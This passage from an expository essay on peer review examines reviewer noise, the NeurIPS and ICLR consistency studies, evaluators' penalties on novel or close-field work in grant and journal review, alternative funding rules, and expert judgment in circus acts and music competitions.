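Foundation Dam's reviewers differed by the fewest points but had the lowest reliability. An intraclass correlation compares the disagreement between reviewers with the differences between applications, and Dam's scores covered the narrowest range of the four. When works are nearly equal, even a little noise can change their order. A low intraclass correlation can therefore mean that the reviewers are erratic or that the works are hard to tell apart.

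### What noise does to an outstanding work

Suppose a gatekeeper accepts the 10% of works with the highest scores, and that quality and scores both follow bell curves. The chance that the gatekeeper accepts a work at the 99th percentile of quality depends on r, the correlation between scores and quality.

1. Measure everything in standard deviations from the mean. The work's quality is then 2.33, and a score needs to be at least 1.28 to reach the top 10%.
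2. The work's expected score is 2.33 × r. If r is 0.5, that is 1.16, slightly below the cutoff.
3. Actual scores scatter around the expected one with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 here.
4. The expected score falls short by 0.12, or 0.14 of that scatter. A bell curve has about 45% of its area beyond this point, so the work gets in 45% of the time.

| Correlation of scores with quality | Expected score | Scatter | Chance of acceptance |
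|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 1.63 | 0.71 | 69% |

These correlations are realistic. If reviewers share no errors, the correlation between a score and quality is the square root of the score's reliability. That gives √0.26, or 0.51, for one Austrian reviewer and 0.71 for an average with a reliability of 0.50. A gatekeeper this selective who relied on one such reviewer would reject a work at the 99th percentile more than half the time. With the full set of reviews, the gatekeeper would still reject it about three times in ten, even if every reviewer were unbiased.

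### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

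| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by each committee | 44 and 43 | 206 and 195 |
| Papers accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Same figure if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

Both times, another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A committee choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of them, so the committees had some skill. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it is based on few papers.

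The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, they chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. The other committee rejected 26 of these 54 choices, or 48%, compared with 51% of ordinary acceptances. Being chosen for special attention therefore made a paper barely more likely to be accepted by the other committee. The organizers also considered how broad an audience each paper would interest, which may have made these choices more subjective.

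Some of the split decisions were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers who had handled these papers what had happened, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

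Cortes and Lawrence also estimated the size of each kind of noise in 2014. They divided the variance of about 6,000 scores into 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on, 1.27 for individual opinions of particular papers, and 0.24 for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency. This last part, level noise, was again the smallest. After removing it, they conclude that about half of a typical score is subjective.

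Disagreement between reviewers may account for more than half of the variation in their scores. If it accounted for half, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averages of three reviews from separate committees should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.29, similar to the figures for grants. Discussion within each committee may have drawn reviewers' scores together, making their independent judgments seem to agree more than they did.

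More recent estimates come from ICLR, which publishes its reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used final scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee and found that it would have reversed 20% to 25% of decisions, with no clear trend over that period. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' pre-discussion scores for the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. In their simulation of a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by score, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% risk of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. Quality here means whatever reviewers agree on, so the simulation leaves out mistakes that reviewers share.

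Reviewers did not become more erratic, at least through 2025. Scores for the same paper varied slightly less, but the differences between papers shrank more, much as they did at Foundation Dam. Most of the damage in 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

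They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, nearly all accepted papers scored well, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. Li and Agha's study of NIH grants found the reverse, with scores most informative at the favorable end. Together, the two studies do not support a general rule about which end of the scale reviewers judge better.

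A newer check compares papers by the same author and depends less on fame. In 2023, Su, Collina and colleagues asked researchers with several submissions to ICML, another machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers before any reviews came in (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025). The team then counted citations over 16 months. Among authors with more than one accepted paper, the papers they ranked highest averaged 27 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 14. When the team sorted the same authors' papers by reviewers' final scores, the highest-scored averaged 26 and the lowest-scored 18, a gap that could have been chance.

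Authors therefore seem to know something about their papers that reviewers' scores do not capture. They may also promote their favorites more, although the result held after controlling for self-citations and how early each paper appeared online.

### What more reviewers can fix

Adding reviewers reduces noise, with diminishing returns. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that giving each 2027 paper as many reviews as papers received in 2026 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or fifty person-years of work. These reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

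Funders have looked for cheaper ways to make reviewers agree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which Foundation Dam randomly assigned 42 reviewers to two kinds of feedback. One group received two personal reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's, and the other received a single report on the committee's scores in general.

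On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 with personal feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. The difference between the groups was not significant. The trial was small, and because every group received feedback, it cannot show whether the feedback caused the overall improvement. But personal feedback on harshness mainly addresses level noise, and the later Norwegian data suggest there was little of it to remove.

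Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but not necessarily on the right answer. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers conferred. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores for the same papers barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. If discussion had made each committee's scores much more accurate, the two committees should also have agreed more with each other.

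Adding reviewers cannot remove an error they all share, such as the wheat bakers' low opinion of injera. The table below uses the selection example to show how much such errors matter. It gives the chance that a work at the 99th percentile of quality is among the 10% accepted, assuming that one review has a reliability of 0.26. The middle column assumes that the reviewers' shared judgment is exactly right. The last column assumes that it correlates 0.6 with true quality, a figure chosen only for illustration.

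| Reviewers | Shared judgment exactly right | Shared judgment correlates 0.6 with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 27% |
| 3 | 71% | 38% |
| 9 | 94% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 56% |

With nine reviewers, noise is a minor problem in the middle column, but in the last column the gatekeeper still rejects the work more than half the time.

Noise and shared error affect authors differently. If a work has an independent 45% chance at each of three journals, its chance of getting into at least one is 83%, so noise delays such work more often than it prevents its publication. An error that reviewers share across a field can recur at each journal. Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, since some variation between reviewers can keep a particular type of paper from being rejected everywhere. Boudreau and colleagues found an example of shared error, in which reviewers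 systematically gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

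## How novelty and distance from the evaluator's own field change the score

Comparing evaluators' scores doesn't reveal an error they all share. To find one, researchers can vary something that should not affect the score, such as who reads a proposal, and see whether the score changes. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) did this with real grant money at a leading US medical school in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*.

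### An experiment with 150 proposals

The school was about to award seed grants for research on endocrine disease, which affects the hormone system. The researchers worked with its administrators to change the usual procedure:

1. An open call brought in 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The top 12 would win $2,500 apiece and set the agenda for a second round worth $1 million.
2. The researchers invited 180 of the school's faculty to act as evaluators, and 142 took part. About a third had published on the disease, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. On average they had 101 publications each.
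3. The researchers divided the proposals at random into ten blocks of 15 and gave each evaluator one block, also at random. This produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal.
4. The evaluators worked alone and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and the authors did not know who the evaluators were.

In ordinary peer review, specialists may receive the hardest proposals, so a low score could reflect either the specialist or the proposal. This study assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so if evaluators close to a proposal's field gave lower scores than distant ones, differences between the proposals could not be the reason.

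To measure intellectual distance, the researchers used Medical Subject Headings, a vocabulary of about 26,600 terms with which librarians index medical papers. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 of these terms. The researchers then wrote the proposal as a list of numbers **p**, with a 1 for each term it had and a 0 for every other term, and wrote the evaluator's past work as a list **e**, which counted the evaluator's papers under each term. The overlap between the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

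cos θ = (**p** · **e**) / (|**p**| |**e**|).

Suppose the vocabulary had only three terms, insulin, obesity and bone, and a proposal concerned the first two, so that **p** = (1, 1, 0). An evaluator with three papers on insulin and four on obesity would have a cosine of 0.99. An evaluator with one paper on obesity and six on bone would have a cosine of 0.12 and so be much more distant. The researchers ranked all the pairings from closest to most distant and used the percentile.

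The researchers used the same terms to measure a proposal's novelty. They checked every pair of terms in the proposal (twelve terms make 66 pairs) against PubMed, which then indexed some 21 million articles. The novelty score was the share of pairs that no earlier article had combined, again converted to a percentile. A proposal's novelty was therefore the same for every evaluator, while its distance could differ from one evaluator to the next.

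### Closer experts gave lower scores

Scores were 1.10 points out of 10 higher when the evaluator's field was most distant from the proposal than when it was closest. Adjusting for each evaluator's general harshness reduced the difference to 0.86. This is a large effect, since scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, or 1.7 after removing average differences between proposals and between evaluators. Scores rose steadily with distance, with no sudden jump for evaluators who worked on almost the same problem as the applicant.

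This is the reverse of the injera case, where the wheat bakers marked the bread down because it was far from what they knew. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that any medical researcher can see a proposal's promise fairly easily, but only someone who knows the subject can see its faults, such as a method that will not work in the tissue being studied. The range of distances was also narrower, closer to wheat bakers judging rye than injera, because all the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers at one institution.

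The experiment cannot show whether the close experts were too harsh or the distant ones too kind, because nobody knew the proposals' true quality. For indirect evidence, the researchers ranked all 150 proposals by the closest expert's score alone and compared this with the ranking by average score. Proposals moved by about 32 places on average, while two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50. The change is large, but much of it must come from replacing 14 opinions with one. When the researchers statistically removed some of the noise from the experts' scores, the two rankings moved further apart, though only among the better proposals. They take this as a sign that experts can make distinctions among good proposals that others miss.

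Distance distorts comparisons between proposals most when their evaluators are at different distances. If one proposal's evaluators are at the 10th percentile of distance and another's are at the 60th, the second starts with an advantage of about half a point. A funder that takes care to find specialists for some proposals but uses generalists for others will therefore penalize the proposals it sends to specialists.

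Evaluators who work close to an applicant's field are harsher in some settings and more favorable in others. In a study of NIH committees that Boudreau and colleagues discuss, Danielle Li found that applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win funding. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, so loyalty to a familiar colleague or school of thought could more easily affect their decisions.

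### Only the most novel proposals lost points

Nobody can assign novelty at random, because changing a proposal's novelty means changing the proposal. The researchers instead adjusted statistically for topic, the author's publications and citations, and features of the text such as length and number of figures. They had this information only for some of the proposals from inside the university, which received 689 scores.

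With these adjustments, a straight line fitted to the scores fell by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal. A more flexible analysis showed that the most novel fifth accounted for nearly all of the drop. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), had made a much broader claim. It described a uniform penalty, in which each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points.

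The novelty result is less secure than the result on distance. Without adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that the penalty grew as they added controls, because a penalty caused by some hidden weakness of novel proposals should have shrunk. But at 14 scores per proposal, the 689 scores cover only about 49 proposals. Novelty is the same for every evaluator of a proposal, so the estimate compares only those proposals, while adjusting for many of their characteristics at once.

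### Noise, self-interest or limited understanding

The researchers tested three explanations for these patterns. The simplest is noise, meaning that evaluators judge a proposal's true quality less precisely the further it lies from their field. Distant evaluators' scores should then scatter more widely around the same average, but the average changed while the scatter stayed the same. Another explanation is that cautious evaluators lower their scores when they are uncertain. That would explain the low scores for novel proposals, but distant evaluators should then have been stricter too, and they weren't.

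Self-interest could lead evaluators to promote work close to their own, because attention to the field benefits everyone in it, or to mark down rivals. If rivalry explained the lower scores for close work, evaluators should have been harshest on proposals that were both close and highly novel, since these pose the greatest threat. The researchers found no such pattern, and no difference by seniority or gender. Their estimates of how the tendency to score close work lower varied across evaluators imply that about 99% had it to some degree.

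These tests make it unlikely that self-interest plays a large role, but they could miss a smaller effect of rivalry. The estimated interaction between distance and novelty was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.5 to 1.7.

The remaining explanation is limited understanding, which economists call bounded rationality. According to this explanation, close experts notice more of a proposal's faults, and all evaluators misread highly novel ideas because they interpret them with mental models built for older ones. Only this explanation of the three fits every result, but it is also flexible. It attributes close experts' low scores to knowing a lot, and the low scores of highly novel proposals to evaluators knowing too little. If close experts had given higher scores, the same explanation could have been that they noticed more of the merits.

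Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals are simply worse on average. Many combinations of ideas may be untried because they are unpromising, in which case low scores would be correct. They argue that the outcomes of novel research vary more, so evaluators who could see true quality should have given novel proposals a wider range of scores, but the actual evaluators did not. This suggests that evaluators had trouble telling good novel proposals from bad ones, but it does not show that they scored novel proposals too low on average.

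### Risk and novelty in NIH renewals

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) distinguish novel research from risky research, though complaints about cautious funders usually treat them as the same thing. They use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project can succeed at all, and a project can be novel or risky without being both.

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was novel and contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly easy to test. They looked for the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. By contrast, Judah Folkman's work on how tumors acquire a blood supply was technically difficult, and its prospects stayed uncertain for over a decade. By then, a follow-up study might have been risky without being new.

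Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, between 1980 and 2015. Researchers can apply for another cycle when one ends, and the NIH renewed the grant after about 45% of cycles. The team measured each cycle's risk in four ways, using the papers it produced, and compared renewal rates after adjusting for the investigator's age, record and institution, among other factors.

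| Measure of risk | Riskiest tenth against the middle | Safest tenth against the middle | Gap between the two | Gap relative to the middle's renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes: distance between the most and least cited papers | −4.4 points | +5.1 points | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Disruption: later work cites the paper but ignores its sources | −2.2 | +8.9 | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting: topics new to the investigator | −2.8 | +4.1 | 6.9 | 15.2% |
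| Standing out: topics that no similar grantee studies | −1.3 | +2.7 | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The riskiest grants did worse on all four measures, but more than half of each gap, and 80% of the gap for disruption, comes from the safest tenth doing unusually well. The NIH seems to have rewarded very safe research more than it penalized very risky research. The most disruptive grants did slightly better than the next most disruptive ones.

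Novelty, measured by how many new combinations of subject headings a grant's papers used, was associated with higher renewal rates. The difference was about as large as the reduction associated with risk. The medical school experiment found the opposite for novelty, but it defined the term differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted a combination only if it had never appeared before. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted any combination that had entered the literature within the previous three years, so a laboratory could score high by joining a two-year-old trend. Their result held when they shortened the period to one year. The renewal committees could also see what the research had produced, whereas the medical school's evaluators had only a plan.

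Risk is harder to interpret when it is measured by looking back at results. A laboratory that did nothing daring but published one popular paper and one that nobody cited would count as risky on the first measure. If its committee then refused to renew the grant, it might be reacting to disappointing work rather than to risk. The study also includes only proposals that had already won funding once, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think the full penalty is larger. They present their results as correlations rather than proof of cause.

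Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the NIH penalizes risk more than a wise funder would, partly because patents later cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. If risky proposals that win do better than safe ones that win, they probably had to meet a higher standard, the same reasoning economists applied to the prolific authors. However, one of the four measures of risk gave the opposite result after adjusting for earlier productivity. In a later revision, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk more strictly, as an investigator's choice, made in advance, to pursue a project with a wider or less predictable range of outcomes than the alternatives. They again find that riskier grants are renewed less often on all four measures. The penalty is larger for new investigators, with a tendency toward a larger penalty for more novel research.

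### Journals that favored novel papers

The strongest evidence against a general bias toward familiar work comes from journals. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analyzes confidential records of about 27,300 manuscripts, both accepted and rejected, from the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals.

They measured novelty from each manuscript's reference list. For every pair of journals a manuscript cited, they compared how often other papers cited the two together with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. This gave each manuscript a range of scores, from very common pairs to very unusual ones. Its novelty was the score at the 10th percentile, near the unusual end, and its conventionality was the median score.

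By these definitions, a paper can score high on both conventionality and novelty. For example, a manuscript might cite nine journals in molecular biology and one in materials science, which makes 45 pairs of journals. Thirty-six of those pairs combine two biology journals, a common combination, so the median pair is highly conventional. The other nine pairs combine biology with materials science. They make up a fifth of the total, enough to include the 10th percentile, so the paper also counts as novel. Its author has added one idea from another field to work that the reviewers already know.

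Journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. Manuscripts that were both highly novel and highly conventional were most likely to be accepted. Manuscripts that cited an unusually wide range of journals did worse, which may be a penalty for interdisciplinary work.

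*Cell* was an exception. Its editors strongly favored novelty and were less likely to send conventional manuscripts to reviewers. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally well, the editors' acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel. Across all the journals, the advantage of novel manuscripts came mainly from editors. Reviewers showed no strong preference for or against novelty, and they didn't disagree more about novel manuscripts than about others.

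Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these results. They took reference lists mostly from published versions, so they had to leave out manuscripts they could not trace to publication. This excluded nearly half of the rejected manuscripts at *Cell*. At the physics journals, they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions, though some of the gap came from missing reference data.

Missing manuscripts could make a journal appear to favor novelty when it doesn't. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If 40 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 30 of the rejected ordinary ones never reach print, researchers will see acceptance rates of 33% (20 of 60) for novel work and 29% (20 of 70) for ordinary work, an apparent advantage of nearly five points. The team did find similar results for 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts whose original files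 they had. This check shows that revision did not create the pattern, but those manuscripts had all reached print too, so it doesn't show whether the missing ones would change it. The much larger preference among *Cell*'s editors would be harder to explain by missing manuscripts.

### Novel papers gain recognition late

Whether gatekeepers undervalue novel work depends on how good the work turns out to be, and the answer changes with time. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed research articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They counted the pairs of journals in each reference list that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. Only 11% of papers had a new pair, and the researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

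One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann that described a microscope with a slicing machine inside it. The microscope photographs a block of tissue, the machine shaves off a thin layer, and the process repeats until researchers can trace individual nerve fibers through the images. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, and each linked *Nature Materials* to a life sciences journal. The work helped revive hopes of mapping the brain's wiring, but it did not enter the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

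Such delays were typical. When the researchers counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1%, but from the fourth year onward they were more likely to be. Short citation counts can therefore make a wrong rejection look right. After 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being in the most-cited 1%. Their odds of being in the least-cited tenth were also higher, by 17%.

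Highly novel papers got most of their recognition outside their own field. The odds of being among the most cited papers in other fields were 62% higher for highly novel papers, but in their own field they had no significant advantage even after 14 years. If the people who cite a paper in its own field resemble the people who review it, reviewers from a single field may undervalue highly novel work.

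Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of comparable papers. Wang and colleagues suspect that leading journals resist novel work, perhaps because impact factors depend on early citations. That is hard to reconcile with the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues had no records of rejections, and researchers with unusual papers may have chosen lower-impact journals from the start. The studies also cover different years and define novelty differently, since a pair of journals can be unusual without being new.

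### Why proposals and finished papers might differ

Teplitskiy and colleagues use a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain why funders might turn down novel ideas that journals welcome. Scientists value findings that change their minds, but a finding can do this only if they doubted it beforehand. Overcoming that doubt takes results, which a proposal doesn't yet have. Unbiased evaluators could therefore reject an idea as a proposal and later welcome it as a finished paper.

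Suppose reviewers give a surprising idea a 10% chance of being true and a safe one an 80% chance. As proposals, the safe idea looks far more likely to succeed. Now suppose both projects go ahead and produce results that are 30 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 30:

- For the surprising idea, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 30 to 9, a probability of 77%.
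- For the safe idea, they go from 4 to 1 up to 120 to 1, a probability of 99%.

The safe idea is still more likely to be true, but the surprising one has changed readers' beliefs by 67 percentage points and the safe one by only 19. A journal that wants to tell its readers something new will prefer the surprising paper.

The main results fit this account reasonably well. Evaluators at the medical school marked down the most novel proposals, and journals accepted novel papers more often. NIH renewals fall in between, because the committee judges a new plan along with the results of the last one. Novelty was associated with success there. But nobody has followed the same ideas through both stages, and the studies cover different fields and use different measures. The same contrast could also appear if many novel ideas are bad, because funders see all of them while journals see mainly the ones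 that worked.

If the account is right, journals' openness to novel papers is little reassurance about funding, because a novel idea that no funder supports may never produce the results that would persuade anyone. Wrongly rejecting a proposal may therefore prevent the work, while a paper that a journal wrongly rejects is usually just delayed. Boudreau and colleagues cite older research which found that scientists later abandoned between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research they belonged to.

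### Funding rules meant to protect novel work

Many funders already set money aside for adventurous research. In 2021, the NIH made 106 awards through its programs for high-risk, high-reward projects. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, these equaled 1.4% of the number of standard research grants and 1.8% of the money. As a cheaper step, Boudreau and colleagues suggest telling evaluators how novel each proposal is by an objective measure and warning them about the errors they are likely to make. Other reforms would change how funders turn reviewers' scores into decisions.

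The NIH averages reviewers' scores and funds proposals from the best average downward until the money runs out, with occasional exceptions. Averaging favors proposals that everyone quite likes over those that some reviewers love and others hate. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked whether scientists would choose the same way. They had 313 biomedical researchers, all past recipients of NIH grants, rank sets of four projects for funding. Each project came with a real title and abstract and 30 invented reviewer scores.

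Participants cared most about the average score, but they also liked disagreement among reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance. Suppose every reviewer gives one project a 7 on a scale where 9 is best, while half give another project a 9 and half give it a 4. The second project has a lower average, 6.5, but its variance of 6.25 is worth about 0.6 points to the typical participant, which puts it slightly ahead at 7.1.

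The preference for projects that divided experts was stronger among scientists whose own research was close to the project. This is compatible with the medical school result, where close experts gave lower scores, because an expert may be quick to see faults and still respect a project that divides other experts. However, when Carson and colleagues told a separate group of 250 scientists that the budget had shrunk, the projects those scientists dropped tended to be the divisive ones.

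Using the full sample's preferences instead of simple averages would change about 5% of funding decisions, and using the closest experts' preferences would change about 10%. The experiment measured what scientists want to fund, not how projects that divide reviewers turn out, so it does not show that these decisions would be better. Neither the medical school's evaluators nor the journals' reviewers disagreed more about novel work, so rewarding disagreement may do little for novelty.

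It could also reward noise. If scores follow a bell curve, the variance calculated from three reviews has a standard error as large as the true variance. With the 30 reviews in the experiment, the error is about a quarter of the true variance. Few funders can collect 30 reviews of each proposal, and with three, a project that appears to divide experts may just have received one erratic score.

A more drastic rule, the "golden ticket", lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal whatever the others think. Supporters argue that one hostile review can get a proposal rejected, and an earlier study that Carson and colleagues cite found that a single negative review cut the chance of funding from about 55% to 25%. But the participants in Carson and colleagues' own study gave very bad and very good scores about equal weight.

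Golden tickets depend on at least one reviewer seeing merit that the others miss. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of loving an excellent but strange proposal. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each also has a 2% chance of loving a poor proposal, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If there are ten poor proposals for every excellent one, tickets would go to more than two poor ones for each excellent one. If the reviewers all misread the strange proposal in the same way, nobody will use a ticket on it. Some foundations have tried golden tickets, and Carson and colleagues mention a related experiment on funding rules that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2023. Comparing how the chosen projects turn out would be a much better test than asking scientists what they prefer.

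A lottery removes the penalty on novelty altogether, but it also discards whatever the reviewers know. Which matters more depends on the size of the penalty. Take the earlier example of a work at the 99th percentile of quality, a funder that accepts the top 10%, and a single reviewer whose scores correlate 0.5 with quality. If scores have the same spread as at the medical school, a penalty for novelty changes the work's chances as follows:

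| Penalty for novelty, on the 10-point scale | Chance of funding |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 0.25 points (the medical school estimate without adjustments) | 40% |
| 1 point | 28% |
| 2.67 points (the estimate with adjustments) | 9% |
| Lottery among all proposals | 10% |

The experiment's two estimates of the penalty for novelty lead to opposite advice. With the smaller penalty, a reviewer is four times as likely as a lottery to fund an outstanding novel proposal, but with the larger one, the lottery is slightly more likely to fund it. A funder could also draw lots only among proposals that score near the cutoff, which would keep most of the reviewers' knowledge. This would help novel proposals that lost a fraction of a point to the penalty, but not those that lost so much that they scored too low to enter the draw.

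## How experts judge new work in the arts

Most citations to a scientific paper come from other specialists, but a song or a circus act usually has to please people outside the profession. Researchers can therefore compare what gatekeepers expect of a work with how its intended audience responds.

### Forecasting the success of circus acts

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), Justin Berg, then a professor at Stanford's business school, made this comparison in the circus industry, where creators devise new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. The participants were 339 circus professionals and 150 laypeople. The professionals included 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*.

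Each participant watched ten videos from a pool of 100 and forecast what percentage of the general public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg compared these forecasts with the responses of 13,248 members of the public, who each watched and rated one randomly chosen video. They could also share it online, or give part of a small cash bonus they had just earned to the performers. About 130 people watched each act, so the estimate of the audience's average reaction was fairly precise.

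Creators were the most accurate at forecasting how other people's acts would do, but they overestimated their own. People who worked as both creators and managers came next, followed by managers, who were no better than laypeople. On one measure, laypeople beat the managers, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*.

Lee (2016), in an article for Stanford, attributes much of the creators' advantage to novel acts. Some unconventional circus acts flopped, but others were among the biggest successes, and managers tended to undervalue them. According to Adam Grant's book *Originals*, quoted in Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers*, creators were about twice as accurate as managers and laypeople in predicting how often people would share a peer's video. Grant also reports that managers were 56% more likely than creators to place a strong, novel act at least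 five ranks too low among the ten they watched, and laypeople were 55% more likely. These percentages are relative, so if creators made that mistake with 10% of such acts, managers would make it with about 16%.

Those figures cover only false rejections. Creators may have missed fewer novel hits because they predicted success for more of the novel acts, including the flops. But they were also more accurate overall, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

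Most of the managers had once been creators, so they had experience making acts. But people choose their jobs, and those who move into management may always have had more conventional taste. Berg therefore ran a laboratory experiment that assigned the roles at random. Some participants thought up new products, as creators do, while others wrote down criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. Those who had thought up products were significantly more likely to rank first the idea consumers had rated highest.

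Berg argues that generating ideas involves divergent thinking, a search through many possible answers, which leaves people open to unusual ways of succeeding, while evaluating ideas relies more on what has worked before. The experiment is good evidence that the role itself affects judgment. But the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so an exercise that only made people like novelty more would have produced the same result without improving their ability to judge quality. Ruling this out would require a second set of products in which the novel idea was a bad one.

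Berg also suggests that people who learn more about their field are likely to become worse at forecasting, or at best stay the same. This seems to conflict with the results for creators, who knew the circus well and still forecast better than the laypeople. Success seemed to harm some creators' judgment. INSEAD Knowledge describes creators with a strong record as especially poor judges, probably because of overconfidence. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, creators lost their advantage over managers when they had poor ideas that succeeded anyway.

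### Playing order and pianists' careers

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels draws lots for the order in which its finalists play. There are normally twelve finalists, and two play each evening for six days. If the jury ranked them purely on merit, a finalist's place in the order would not affect their ranking on average.

In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (1996), Flôres and Ginsburgh found that musicians who played first were less likely to finish near the top, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to, especially in the piano contests. In *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001), Glejser and Heyndels also found strong evidence of bias in the piano and violin rankings from 1956 to 1999.

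The jury's unfamiliarity with the music may be part of the reason. Finalists have to play a concerto written for the competition, and on the first evening it is new to almost everyone in the hall. By the fifth day, the jury has heard it eight times and can more easily separate the pianist's contribution from the composer's. Jurors may also hold back their highest marks early on in case someone better follows.

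The draw also helps show whether a high rank advances a pianist's career or whether better pianists simply get both high ranks and better careers. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used eleven consecutive piano competitions with twelve finalists each, or 132 pianists in all. Because the lots are random, pianists who draw a good slot are no more talented on average than those who draw a bad one. If they still have better careers, the likely reason is the higher rank the slot gave them.

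The simplest form of the calculation is

effect of one place in the ranking = difference in later success / difference in rank,

where both differences are between pianists with good and bad slots. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that pianists in good slots finish two places higher and go on to make three more recordings each. One place would then be worth 1.5 recordings. The method assumes that playing order affects careers only through rank. That might not be quite true, since agents and critics in the hall could also be more impressed by the later performers.

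*Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that a high score improves a pianist's later success. Some winners therefore succeed partly because they won, which resembles the halo effect of famous journals.

### When the audience and the jury disagree

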